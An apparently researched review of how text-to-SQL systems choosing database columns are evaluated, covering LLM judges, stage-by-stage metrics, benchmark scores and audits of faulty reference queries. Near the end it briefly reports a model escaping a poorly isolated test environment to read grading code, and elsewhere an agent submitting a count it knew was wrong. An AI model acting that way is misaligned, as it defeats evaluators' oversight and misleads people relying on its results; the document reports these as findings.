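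Kim and colleagues' FLEX method gives the judge the question, the schema, any background notes from the benchmark, both queries, and detailed criteria. If the queries return the same results, the judge checks for errors that the match might hide, including tables and columns that don't fit the question. If the results differ, it checks whether the difference is acceptable or the reference query is wrong.

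The judge sees the results only when they differ. When Kim and colleagues showed it matching results as well, it accepted more wrong queries.

They compared several judges with the experts' verdicts on the same 200 queries. Agreement is again Cohen's kappa, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Method | Agreement with experts | Right about the 100 passes | Right about the 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
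| Execution accuracy | 0.62 | 79 | 83 |
| LLM-SQL-Solver, an earlier judge using GPT-4o | 0.52 | 70 | 83 |
| FLEX with GPT-4o | 0.87 | 88 | 99 |
| FLEX without the background notes | 0.79 | 82 | 97 |
| FLEX without the detailed criteria | 0.74 | 81 | 93 |
| FLEX without the reference query and its result | 0.29 | 72 | 56 |

With full information, the judge was much better than execution accuracy, and it cost only about $6 for BIRD's 1,534 development questions. Without the reference query, it was far worse than comparing results. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably do better in that last row. But it would still need a reference query or the company's definitions to determine which date counts for revenue.

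The judge was better at accepting correct queries than at rejecting wrong ones. It made 12 mistakes on the passes, and if all 12 were wrong queries that it accepted, it caught only 9 of the 21 false passes. This may explain why the 50 systems' scores rose by about 2.6 points on average when Kim and colleagues re-scored them with the judge, even though the experts' verdicts suggest that execution accuracy scores are too high. A team worried about silent errors should therefore have a person check some of the queries that the judge accepts.

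Another option is a smaller model trained for the task. *Towards Database-Free Text-to-SQL Evaluation* describes a neural network that compares the two queries' execution plans, the steps a database would take to run them. The network needs only the schema, so teams that can't share their data can still use it. Like a judge's verdict, its output is a prediction and doesn't prove that the queries are equivalent.

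### Measuring each stage

A score for the final answer doesn't show which part of a system chose the wrong column. *NL2SQLBench* (Hou, Pei and colleagues, 2026) measures three stages separately: selecting the schema, writing candidate queries and revising them. The study tested ten systems on BIRD and ScienceBenchmark, a collection of three scientific databases, using DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini.

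For schema selection, they calculate precision, recall and F1 separately for tables and columns. For the candidate queries, they report three rates that add up to 100%. The correct rate is the same as execution accuracy, the incorrect rate is the share of queries that run but return the wrong result, and the error rate is the share that fail to run.

Of these, the incorrect rate comes closest to measuring the silent errors a user would encounter. With DeepSeek-V3 on BIRD, the incorrect rate ranged from 31% to 50% and the error rate from 3% to 12%. These figures are for queries before revision and include wrong filters and joins as well as wrong columns.

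Some systems write several candidates and then choose one. For these, Hou and colleagues report Pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* candidates is correct:

$$\text{Pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{at least one of } \hat{Q}_{i,1}, \ldots, \hat{Q}_{i,k} \text{ is correct}\right]$$

A system that wrote one query for each combination of date and amount in `orders` would have a Pass@4 of 100% on March revenue. The manager sees only one of the four answers, so the system still has to pick the right one. The systems that Hou and colleagues tested chose poorly. Their final accuracy was lower than their Pass@5, even though some wrote 20 candidate queries.

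For the revision stage, the measures track how queries move between the three groups. One system, GSR, shows why this is useful. These are its results on ScienceBenchmark's 299 questions with DeepSeek-V3, converted from percentages into numbers of queries:

| Measure | What it counts | GSR |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect-to-correct | wrong results that revision fixed | 20 of 142 (14%) |
| Error-to-correct | failed queries that revision fixed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
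| Correct-to-incorrect and correct-to-error | correct queries that revision broke | 62 of 121 (51%) |
| Correctness improvement | change in the number correct, divided by the number before | from 121 to 91 (-25%) |

Revision fixed 32 queries and broke 62. A report that gave only the repairs would have made a harmful step look useful.

With these measures, a team can trace a single wrong column to the step that caused it. If the schema selection left out `inv_dt`, that step caused the error. If the selection included it but every candidate query used `order_dt`, the model misread the question or the schema. If a candidate used `inv_dt` but the final query didn't, the error came from the revision or the final choice. A coding agent has no fixed stages, but its log records which columns it looked at before it wrote the query, so a team can make much the same comparison.

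### Which measure answers which question?

| What the team wants to know | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model reproduce the reference query? | exact match | fails most correct queries |
| How often is the result right on today's data? | execution accuracy, preferably allowing extra columns | passes coincidental matches |
| Would the query still be right if the data changed? | several databases, or a formal search | may test data that could never occur |
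| Did the query use the intended columns? | column recall and precision | penalises valid alternatives and ignores wrong filters or formulas |
| Which columns does the system keep missing? | recall for each column | needs several questions per column |
| Did the schema filter keep everything needed? | perfect recall, with the share of the schema kept | penalises filters that keep a valid alternative |
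| Is a query with a different result still acceptable? | a language model as judge, with the reference query | may not know the company's definitions |
| How often does a query run but return a wrong result? | incorrect rate | doesn't separate wrong columns from other mistakes |
| Which part of the system caused the error? | stage-by-stage measures | harder to apply to agents without fixed stages |

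## Which benchmarks test column choice, and how do current models score?

Most published scores come from a few public benchmarks, which supply the questions, databases and reference queries that all of these measures need. Some benchmarks barely test column choice because their databases are small and their column names are clear. Others have hundreds of cryptic columns per database but also require very long queries, so a low score may have little to do with column choice.

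The best published scores range from 96.7% on one version of Spider 2.0 to 11.4% on BEAVER. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026), in *Argo-Bench*, go beyond SQL and grade the decisions an agent makes in a simulated company. The sizes of the first four benchmarks in this table come from Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024), in *BEAVER*, a paper they have since updated with a much larger set of questions:

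| Benchmark | Average database | What makes columns hard to choose | Questions and extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 5 tables, 26 columns | very little | written for the benchmark, no extra information |
| BIRD | 7 tables, 73 columns | coded names and untidy values in some databases | written for the benchmark, with hints |
| Spider 2.0 | 53 tables, 804 columns | long schemas with many near-identical tables | company-style tasks on mostly public data, with documentation |
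| BEAVER | 102 tables, 869 columns | cryptic names, overlapping tables, undeclared joins | from company query logs, or built from patterns in them |
| LiveSQLBench-Large | 54 tables, 984 columns | mostly abbreviated or coded names | new databases with each release |
| EntSQL | 2 tables, 99 columns | terms that only company documents define | from real users' logs, with documents or short notes |
| ESQ-Bench | 10 to 177 tables | the same name with different meanings | written for the benchmark, on invented data |
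| Argo-Bench | 235 tables | facts spread over many linked tables | business tasks in a simulated company |

### Spider and BIRD

Spider, a benchmark from 2018, has column names that are mostly ordinary words, and its reference queries use fewer than two tables on average. By 2024, leading systems were answering more than 91% of its questions correctly, so it no longer separates good systems from each other.

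BIRD followed in 2023 with larger databases and real, often untidy data. It also gives the model a written hint with the question. In an example from the BIRD paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, the hint is that a loan requires the account type to be "owner", from which the model can infer that it should filter the `type` column of the `account` table for `OWNER`.

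Hints like this leave the model with much less column choice to make. For the manager's question about March, a hint might read "revenue refers to the sum of `amt_net` by `inv_dt`", which would give the model every column it needs. On BIRD's hidden test questions, an IBM system from May 2024 scored 67.9% with hints and 57.1% without them. ChatGPT had scored 39.3% and 26.8% a year earlier. A company can write general definitions in advance, but not hints for questions nobody has asked yet. BIRD scores with hints therefore probably overstate how well a system would choose columns in a company's own database.

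As of 24 September 2026, the top entry on BIRD's leaderboard scored 82.4%, compared with 93.0% for a group of data engineers and database students. Google Cloud reports a score of 76.1% in a separate single-model track, which restricts elaborate preparation, search and agents.

BIRD's databases are also too small to test table search. They average seven tables each, so a list of ten usually includes them all. Zeng and colleagues found that a strong search model placed 98.5% of the needed tables in its top ten on BIRD and 64% on BEAVER.

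### Spider 2.0

The most widely reported version of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* is Spider 2.0-Snow, which has 547 questions on databases hosted by Snowflake. By 24 September 2026, the best score on it was 96.7%, up from about 24% when the benchmark came out in late 2024. People still quote figures like the earlier one as evidence that models can't handle company databases.

This doesn't mean that column choice is solved, because the average of 804 columns per database makes it look harder than it is. Tomitsuka and colleagues found that at least two thirds of the tables in the databases are copies of another table, split by date, place or version. If the company in the `orders` example kept one table per day, March would have 31 tables and 124 columns, but the model would still have only two kinds of date and two kinds of amount to choose from.

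XLANG Lab has also published the answers to all the questions so that developers can test their own systems, but only a few of the reference queries. Many of the released queries contain errors, so a system that agrees with the benchmark 96.7% of the time has probably learned to reproduce some of the benchmark's mistakes.

The leaderboard ranks whole systems, and the software around a model can matter more than the model. DeepSeek-R1 scores 10.6% in XLANG Lab's basic agent, 54.8% in AutoLink, the schema filter that explores the database, and 63.8% in DSR-SQL. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 25.8% in the basic agent and 61.4% in one built by the Chinese delivery company Meituan. A team that picks a model from this leaderboard won't get the same accuracy unless it also uses the same system.

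### BEAVER

BEAVER has the most detailed information about columns. Its newest version covers three private data warehouses: one for a university's courses and buildings, one for a research laboratory's computers and one for a housing residence. Together they have 812 tables and almost 7,000 columns.

To answer a question about "all rooms in the Stata building", the model has to look up the building's number, 32, in a separate table of buildings, because the table of rooms has no building names, only codes in a column called `FCLT_BUILDING_KEY`. To find the courses taught in those rooms, it then has to match `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` to `MEET_PLACE` in the course catalogue, although the column names have nothing in common and no foreign key links them.

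*BenchPress* (2025), a paper on a tool for building benchmarks, gives two more reasons why BEAVER's columns are hard to tell apart. Warehouses combine tables from different internal systems, which leads to duplicates and inconsistencies. They may also use few data types, so the model can't rule out columns by type.

Chen and colleagues could obtain only one month of query logs and reports, which yielded 254 usable queries. They extracted common patterns from these and had GPT-5.2 combine them with other tables and columns. This added 8,874 queries, which experts checked, for a total of 9,128. The annotators wrote each question to mention every filter in the query. Real users are usually vaguer, so column choice may be harder in practice.

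The best result was 11.4%, from an agent called ReFoRCE with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Averaged over seven models, ReFoRCE had these scores:

| Information given to the system | Correct answers | Column F1 | Join key F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely tables, found by search | 9.5% | 61.6% | 35.5% |
| Correct tables, join keys and columns | 18.9% | 82.1% | 71.9% |
| All of these, plus domain facts and a breakdown of the question | 25.9% | 83.4% | 75.7% |

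Poor column choice is clearly part of the problem, since column F1 is only about 62% without hints. But four fifths of the answers were still wrong when hints gave the model the right columns. Chen and colleagues classified 275 of these errors. Wrong columns made up 12.5%, while structural errors such as faulty grouping, sorting or functions made up 46.8%.

BEAVER's results by question type also show that most of its difficulty comes from the length and structure of the queries. ReFoRCE correctly answered 32.0% of the short queries that needed domain knowledge but only 7.2% of the complex ones that needed none, although both came from the same warehouses. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and these low scores could become outdated quickly, as Spider 2.0's did.

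### LiveSQLBench, EntSQL and ESQ-Bench

Zeng and colleagues' study of search showed that LiveSQLBench is a strong test of cryptic names. Its tasks include both reading and changing databases. According to LiveSQLBench, a program checks reading tasks by comparing their results with reference results, and checks the other tasks by running test cases. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, listed one model, MiniMax M3, at 40.2%. Database size varies by release, from about 127 columns to more than 1,340, so a score means little unless the release is specified.

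*EntSQL* shows that a small schema can be very hard. Its 1,066 questions come from logs of real users in areas such as finance and human resources. Its 35 tables have 1,489 columns, about 43 each. For 96% of the questions, the model needs company knowledge that is in neither the question nor the schema, such as how the company defines a metric or a financial year.

The best system was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It answered 6.8% of the questions correctly from the schema alone, 15.9% with a company document of several thousand words or word pieces, and 21.4% with a short note of the relevant rules. Human experts answered a sample of 212 questions under the same conditions:

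| Information given | Claude Code | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and schema | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| With the long document | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| With the short note | 20.3% | 84.0% |

The experts scored 84%, so most of the questions are answerable. Claude Code scored far below them even with the short note, so finding the right rule is only part of the difficulty for a model. On the 351 finance questions, the eight systems averaged close to zero even with the note. *EntSQL* scores only the final result, so it can't show how many of these failures began with a wrong column.

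ESQ-Bench is the only one of these benchmarks that grades its schemas by how confusing the column names are. Mishra and colleagues counted the column names that appear in at least three tables with different kinds of values, such as a `STATUS` column that describes a portfolio in one table and a compliance rule in another. They divided this count by the total number of columns. They also measured the share of columns with abbreviated names in the style of old systems:

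| Level | Tables per schema | Ambiguous names | Abbreviated names | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 10 | 0% | 0% | 87.4% | 79.8% |
| Moderate | 48 to 52 | 7% to 9% | 18% to 22% | 74.9% | 60.3% |
| Complex | 168 to 177 | 21% to 24% | 57% to 61% | 68.7% | 57.2% |

Accuracy falls as the names get worse, but the harder levels also have fewer declared keys and need more advanced SQL. Only 45 of the 550 questions specifically test ambiguous terms, overlapping tables or old-style names, so the overall scores are a poor measure of column choice. In an earlier pilot with 142 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy instead rose with complexity, from 75.6% at the simple level to 95.8% at the complex one.

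### Argo-Bench: grading the consequences

Argo-Bench, from October 2026, simulates a food delivery company in New York in 2024, with 81 million orders. Tomitsuka and colleagues at TextQL, a data-agent company, exported the simulated records to a warehouse of 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The warehouse is modelled on Oracle E-Business Suite, a widely used system for running a company's finances and operations.

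Each of the 210 tasks works like this:

1. The agent receives a request in ordinary language, such as finding fraudulent accounts, forecasting a cost or deciding where to cut a budget.
2. It explores the warehouse with queries and can use Python for statistics and machine learning.
3. It submits a decision or a result, such as a list of accounts to ban, instead of a query.
4. The grader scores the submission using facts that the warehouse leaves out. For example, it scores a list of bans by the fraud losses they prevent, minus the revenue lost by banning honest customers.

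Comparing an agent's answer with a reference query shows only whether the agent agrees with the person who wrote the query. Here, the simulator records which couriers stole orders, including thefts the company never detected.

Tomitsuka and colleagues tested 14 models available in September 2026. These are the four best, with the share of tasks on which they scored at least 95 out of 100 and their average scores by type of task:

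| Model | Tasks scoring 95+ | Average | Finance | Dashboards | Compliance | Fraud | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% | 59.5 | 90.0 | 84.6 | 81.6 | 66.1 | 35.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.6% | 51.8 | 75.6 | 54.1 | 86.9 | 62.5 | 34.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | 51.8 | 85.8 | 71.0 | 85.7 | 48.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8% | 49.5 | 87.1 | 63.4 | 82.8 | 47.6 | 38.4 |

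Much of the difficulty comes from forecasting rather than column choice. About 72 of the 210 tasks involve forecasts, and they account for roughly half of the points Opus 5.5 lost. An agent can read all the right columns and still predict next month's costs badly. Across all models, the ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so only 45% of the time. Finance tasks are closer to ordinary business questions, and Opus 5.5 averaged 90 on those.

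One task, however, tests for the same kind of mistake as counting revenue by order date. The agent must work out whether discount offers paid off for members and non-members. A member whose card is declined keeps the benefits for seven days and then loses them, but the contract stays open for weeks. In 24 failed runs, the agent used the contract dates to determine membership, and seven of those runs had every other figure right to within a few dollars. Three runs succeeded by reconstructing membership from the billing history. In one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol started with the contract dates, then found 1,057 "member" orders that had received no member benefit and started over.

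In another task, no column holds the right number. The agent has to count the location reports the couriers' app sent. The app sends an idle report every half hour, but the warehouse keeps only one per hour. Of 47 completed runs, 46 got every monthly count wrong. GPT-6 Astra detected the discrepancy and wrote that its count didn't establish the true number, but submitted it anyway.

Other agents answered the wrong business question. When asked to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses, GPT-6 Astra cut them where they bought the fewest hours of work. But the company pays these bonuses to avoid more expensive surge pay, so the plan lost $86,281. Opus 5.5's plan accounted for that purpose and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. The average score rose from 18.5 to 61.7 when the request included the purpose of the bonuses and the fact that the company had withheld some of them as an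 experiment.

Argo-Bench leaves out one of the main causes of wrong columns. Its warehouse has no outdated tables that overlap with current ones and no figures that disagree, because either would make the correct answer uncertain. The consultants who helped design it called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems. An agent that does well on Argo-Bench could still pick an abandoned copy of the revenue table at a real company.

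### Why scores on different benchmarks can't be compared

The highest published scores show how little the percentages have in common:

| Benchmark | Best score | System | Date | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | over 91% | several | by 2024 | result matches the reference |
| BIRD | 82.4% | top leaderboard entry | September 2026 | result matches the reference |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 96.7% | top leaderboard entry | September 2026 | result matches the reference |
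| BEAVER | 11.4% | ReFoRCE with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | models from 2025 | result matches the reference |
| LiveSQLBench | 40.2% | MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | result matches, or test cases pass |
| EntSQL, with documents | 15.9% | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | June 2026 | result matches the reference |
| ESQ-Bench, complex level, with schema linking in the prompt | 68.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June 2026 | result matches, among queries that ran |
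| Argo-Bench | 34.8% | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | task scores at least 95 out of 100 |

The same model in the same agent can score very differently on different benchmarks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 57.7% on Spider 2.0-Snow in the test by Pham and colleagues, but only 15.9% on the EntSQL questions with documents. EntSQL's schemas are far smaller, so the number of columns can't explain the gap. Its questions depend on private business rules, and its reference queries average 389 tokens, compared with 145 for Spider 2.0.

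ESQ-Bench's scores leave out queries that failed to run, so a system can score lower because it produces queries that run for more of the hard questions. At the complex level, GPT-4o scored 57.2% with schema linking in the prompt and 77.8% without it. Mishra and colleagues explain that fewer queries ran without schema linking, and those that did tended to be the easier ones.

Scores on different versions of the same benchmark aren't comparable either. When the BIRD team corrected its development questions in September 2023, GPT-4's score rose from 46.4% to 49.2% and ChatGPT's from 37.2% to 42.2%. BIRD (2025) describes another release, from November 2025, with revised questions, hints and reference queries. BEAVER has changed even more. Zeng and colleagues used a version with 209 questions covering two of the three warehouses, while the newest version has 9,128 questions.

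### Schemas and answers that models saw in training

A model's training data may include a public benchmark's schema, its answers or both. A model trained on tutorials about the database may interpret a cryptic column correctly without a description, and one trained on the question and its reference query may reproduce the columns in that query. This exposure won't help a model choose columns from a private table like `orders`.

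Spider is probably the most exposed of these benchmarks to memorization, as the rewording test by Safarzadeh and colleagues suggested. BIRD keeps its test questions hidden, so developers must submit their systems for scoring. In July 2024, the top system scored 71.8% on the hidden questions and 67.2% on the published development questions. The higher score on the hidden questions suggests that the system did not rely heavily on memory, although the two sets may differ in difficulty.

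Models may have seen both the schemas and the answers of Spider 2.0 during training. Two thirds of its Snow questions use Google's public datasets, and another quarter use sample databases. Tutorials and textbooks describe many of these schemas, and the answers have been public since December 2024. Chen and colleagues contrast ReFoRCE's 62.9% on Spider 2.0 with its 11.4% on BEAVER, whose warehouses are private. Exposure probably explains some of that gap, but BEAVER's queries are also more than twice as long, and the Spider 2.0 result used a different model, OpenAI's o3.

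Newer benchmarks try to prevent exposure. LiveSQLBench adds new databases with each release, and its leaderboard can limit scores to a chosen range of months. The EntSQL team keeps its reference queries private. Tomitsuka and colleagues published one version of their simulated company but score models on another, with different customers, couriers and answers. Using a separate version protects the answers better than the schema, because Oracle publishes the names and meanings of its standard tables and columns.

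Agents can also find answers during a test. While Tomitsuka and colleagues were developing Argo-Bench, one model escaped from a poorly isolated test environment and read the grading code. They fixed the isolation and cut off internet access for the final runs.

### Which benchmarks report results for columns?

Of the eight benchmarks in the tables, BEAVER has the most useful column results. Its annotators linked phrases in each question to columns, such as "Stata building" to `FCLT_BUILDING_KEY`, so a developer can see which phrase a system misunderstood. The published column F1 is less specific because it covers each query as a whole.

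NL2SQL Leaderboard's *Benchmarking Natural Language to SQL Conversion Models and Agents* also includes fields for column precision, recall and F1, though at least one of its datasets has no results yet. It calculates these scores only for queries that run. The database would reject a query with an invented column name, so that error would not lower a model's column scores.

Two smaller studies described earlier, SNAILS and the Dutch statistics benchmark, also measure column choice in finished queries.

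Teams can calculate column recall themselves for BIRD's development questions and BEAVER, because the reference queries are public. They can't for most of Spider 2.0, because XLANG Lab has published the answers but few of the queries.

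## How often are the benchmarks' own answers wrong?

A benchmark marks the right column as correct only if its reference query uses that column. Suppose a benchmark included the manager's question about March revenue, and its reference query filtered by `order_dt`. A system that returned 350 would fail, and one that returned 550 would pass.

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found at least one fault in 263 of 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 Spider 2.0 questions (62.8%). The fault could lie in the question, the hint or the reference query, so the share of wrong reference queries is lower.

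### How the audit worked

The BIRD questions came from Mini-Dev, a set of 500 that the BIRD team picked from its development questions, two of them duplicates. The Spider 2.0 questions were the 121 in the Snowflake version that had a public reference query. Jin and colleagues checked them in three steps:

1. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 model read the question, any hint, the reference query and the schema. It could run up to 30 rounds of queries, each testing one aspect of the reference query, before writing a report.
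2. Two of the researchers independently checked every question the agent had flagged. They ran further queries and looked up specialist terms, and all four researchers discussed any disagreement.
3. They searched the same databases for repeats of the mistakes they had found. For BIRD, they also added the errors from an earlier review by the company Arcwise.

The agent flagged 274 BIRD questions as faulty, and the researchers agreed on 228 (83%). On Spider 2.0, they agreed on 70 of 79. They did not review every question the agent passed, so the totals may leave out some faults.

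They sorted the faults into four types, and a question could have more than one:

| Fault | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0 | Example from BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't match the question | 77 (29%) | 37 (49%) | the question excludes the limits of a range, but the query includes them |
| Query misreads the data or schema | 152 (58%) | 44 (58%) | the query sorts lap times as text, which puts 11 minutes before 2 |
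| Wrong specialist knowledge | 28 (11%) | 9 (12%) | the hint equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten |
| Ambiguous question | 78 (30%) | 18 (24%) | several races are called the French Grand Prix |

Misreading the data or schema was the most common fault in both benchmarks. This category includes wrong columns, duplicated rows and missing conversions, and Jin and colleagues don't count wrong-column errors separately.

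### Annotators choose wrong columns too

The annotators who wrote these questions and queries made some of the same mistakes as the models. One BIRD database, taken from an online forum, records the owner of each post in one table and everyone who edited it in another. Six questions use phrases such as "posted by" or "his post", but their reference queries look up the editors. A model that correctly returned the owner would be marked wrong whenever the owner and editors were different people.

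Another database covers California schools. Its `rtype` column shows whether a row describes a school or a district, but BIRD describes the column as "unuseful". In five questions about schools, the reference query leaves out the filter on `rtype`. A model that follows the description will also leave out the filter, and the benchmark will mark its query correct.

A medical question asks for the "doctor's diagnosis", but the `Patient` and `Examination` tables both have a `Diagnosis` column, and neither the question nor the hint specifies which to use. In Spider 2.0, two queries that count patent citations join the tables on the wrong identifier, although a third query uses the right one.

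Liu and colleagues had already found errors like these while building NL2SQL-BUGs. They used GPT-4o to look for faulty reference queries, checked its findings by hand, and confirmed 106 in BIRD (6.9% of the development questions) and 16 in Spider (1.6%). The BIRD errors include the query that returns superheroes' aliases instead of their full names. Another BIRD query, meant to find the four football teams with the highest build-up speed, ranks teams by `buildUpPlayDribbling`. The published correction reverses the sort order but keeps the wrong column, so the reviewers seem to have missed that error too.

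Errors like these also distort column recall. If a reference query reads the editor's column, a system that correctly reads the owner's column scores lower. A team that calculates recall on BIRD should check some of the mismatches before blaming the model.

### Why audits disagree

Published error rates for BIRD range from 7% to more than 50%. In one of the later audits, reported in *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students independently reviewed 200 random development questions, and two professors settled their disagreements. They found faults in 68 of the questions (34%). Zhou and colleagues also cite a manual check by Yang and colleagues, which found faults in half of the development questions.

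| Audit | BIRD questions | Method | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1,534 | people checked what GPT-4o had flagged | 6.9% |
| Arcwise | 498 (Mini-Dev) | people looked for errors | 32.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200, chosen at random | two people reviewed every question | 34.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,534 | people looked for errors | 50.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | 498 (Mini-Dev) | people checked an agent's findings and added Arcwise's | 52.8% |

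The lowest figure is probably an underestimate, because Liu and colleagues could confirm only the errors that GPT-4o flagged. The other figures differ partly because the auditors used different standards.

Jin and colleagues count an ambiguous question as faulty even if the reference query is one reasonable answer to it. Without the 78 ambiguous questions, the count of faulty questions in BIRD falls to 185, or 37%. In Spider 2.0, the same exclusion leaves 58 faulty questions out of 121, or 48%. These figures are minimums because some of the ambiguous questions also had other faults.

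The team released two corrected versions of Mini-Dev, which can be used to estimate the share of wrong reference queries. According to *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, the team changed 80 queries (16.1%) in the version that keeps the original questions and hints, and 132 (26.5%) in the version that also corrects them. By the first count, about one reference query in six contradicts its own question and hint. But the same team changed 41 queries in a random sample of 100 development questions, described below, so the share for BIRD as a whole could be much higher.

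Some of the faults concern ties and duplicates. Zhou and colleagues built a test set with 166 faulty questions, and 71 of the corrections involved LIMIT, which caps the number of rows, or DISTINCT, which removes duplicates. In one case, the reference query returns a single account although several fit the question. BIRD's website had announced in July 2023 that queries with and without tied results were both valid. An auditor who ignores that rule will report more errors, but the extra errors will have little to do with column choice.

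Even careful reviewers disagree about individual questions. Zhou and colleagues' two students agreed on 86% of the questions in the test set before the professors stepped in. Jin and colleagues have also revised their own judgements. An earlier version of their audit, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, gave an error rate of 66.1% for Spider 2.0, which would be 80 of the 121 questions instead of 76. In a preprint of the later paper, they wrote that Formula 1 drivers listed as one or more laps behind had finished the race, and that BIRD was wrong to leave them out. The published version counts them as finishers only if they covered 90% of the winner's distance.

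Both headline figures describe releases that the benchmark teams have since updated. The audit used the first version of Mini-Dev, which the BIRD team revised in July 2025, and a copy of Spider 2.0 from August 2025, two months before its reference queries changed. The 121 Spider 2.0 questions are not a random sample of the 547, so the error rate for the rest could be higher or lower.

### What happens to the rankings

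To test whether the faults affect comparisons between systems, Jin and colleagues took 100 random items from BIRD's development set and corrected 48. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions, 17 hints and one column description, often changing several parts of the same item. For six items, they also edited the database so that a wrong query could no longer return the right result by coincidence. They then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions.

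Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected questions and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, while a version of CodeS trained for the task fell from 56% to 52%. The order of the systems changed too, as these six show:

| System | Rank on original questions | Rank on corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
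| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS gained 26 correct answers and lost a few others. For 12 of the 26, only the reference query had changed, and in 11 of those cases CHESS's original query matched the corrected one, so it had been right but scored as wrong. In the other 14, the question or hint had changed too, so part of the improvement may come from clearer questions. CodeS lost two answers because its queries, like the annotators' original ones, counted duplicates that should have been removed.

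Jin and colleagues compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was fairly representative, but a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected questions.

With only 16 systems, that 0.32 is very uncertain; by a rough calculation, the true value could be anywhere between -0.2 and 0.7. Each question also counts for a whole percentage point, so two or three answers can move a system several places. The experiment is good evidence that faulty questions change the order of systems, but not that a system would typically move by the five places found here.

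The ranking of systems also depends on how the faults are corrected. When people fixed only the reference queries, and not the questions or hints, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected set. A system that is good at guessing what an unclear question means may do well when only the queries are fixed but lose that advantage once the questions are fixed too.

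An earlier study, *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, reported a similar reversal. Models given a simple prompt and no examples did better on corrected BIRD queries than the leading prompting methods of the time. Some of the apparent benefit of elaborate methods may therefore have come from matching patterns specific to the benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues calculate that if 37% of the 1,534 development questions are faulty, the faults alone could explain a gap of less than 5.1 percentage points between two systems. The top system led each of the next 20 by less than that. The estimate is deliberately cautious because it assumes that correcting any faulty question would help one system and hurt the other. Corrections usually affect similar systems in the same way, so a somewhat smaller lead could still be real.

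### Have corrected releases solved the problem?

The BIRD team has corrected its development questions more than once. In releasing the September 2023 version, it said it had checked every case and fixed all the errors it found. For the November 2025 version, a team that included five doctoral researchers, industry engineers and master's students reviewed every question again (BIRD, 2025). Zhou and colleagues report that 475 of its reference queries differ from those in an older copy.

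Of the 68 faulty questions in Zhou and colleagues' random sample, 47 were unchanged in the new release. To estimate the error rate for the whole set, Zhou and colleagues had four language models write a query for every question. A program compared those queries with the reference query, taking into account how reliable each model tends to be for each kind of SQL, and flagged 37.2% of the questions as faulty.

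The program makes mistakes, so they tested it on 200 questions that people had checked. It caught 86% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the good ones. The true rate then follows from a standard correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged} - \text{false alarms}}{\text{caught} - \text{false alarms}} = \frac{0.372 - 0.09}{0.86 - 0.09} \approx 0.37$$

The margin of error runs from 30% to 43%. The same method gave 39% for the older copy, so the update made little measurable difference. It gave 27% for Spider, far more than the 1.6% found earlier with help from GPT-4o.

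The BIRD team answers part of the criticism in its notes on the new release. It describes ambiguity as "an inherent feature of natural language" and plans a leaderboard in which systems can ask for clarification. That would be a sensible way to handle the two `Diagnosis` columns, but it would not help with a query that returns a post's editor when the question clearly asks for its owner.

In October 2025, XLANG Lab announced a major update to Spider 2.0 that repaired the scoring program and recalculated the affected scores. Newer reference queries don't solve every problem, though. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* reports that the largest source of mismatches was data that had changed since the answers were stored. Many of the public datasets are updated continuously, so a correct query can return a different number today. Emergence AI sells data tools, but this problem is easy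 to verify by rerunning the same query.

Developers who want cleaner questions can use the corrected versions of Mini-Dev, but these still reflect one team's judgement about what each question means. A system that interprets a question differently from that team will lose points.

### When a score is higher than the share of correct questions

The best score on Spider 2.0-Snow is 96.7%, although the audit found no fault in only 37.2% of the questions it checked. Suppose the same proportion applied to the whole benchmark today, and the top system answered every sound question correctly. It would still have to match the reference on most of the faulty ones:

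$$\frac{0.967 - 0.372}{1 - 0.372} \approx 0.95$$

This doesn't prove that the system has learned 95% of the benchmark's mistakes. A faulty query can return the right result on the current data, and a system can interpret an ambiguous question the same way the annotator did. The October 2025 update may also have removed many of the faults. But some matches are hard to explain by skill. For seven of the audited questions, a system had to delete quotation marks from its results to pass, though the questions didn't mention this and a user would have no reason to want it. A developer could learn of the requirement from the published answers.

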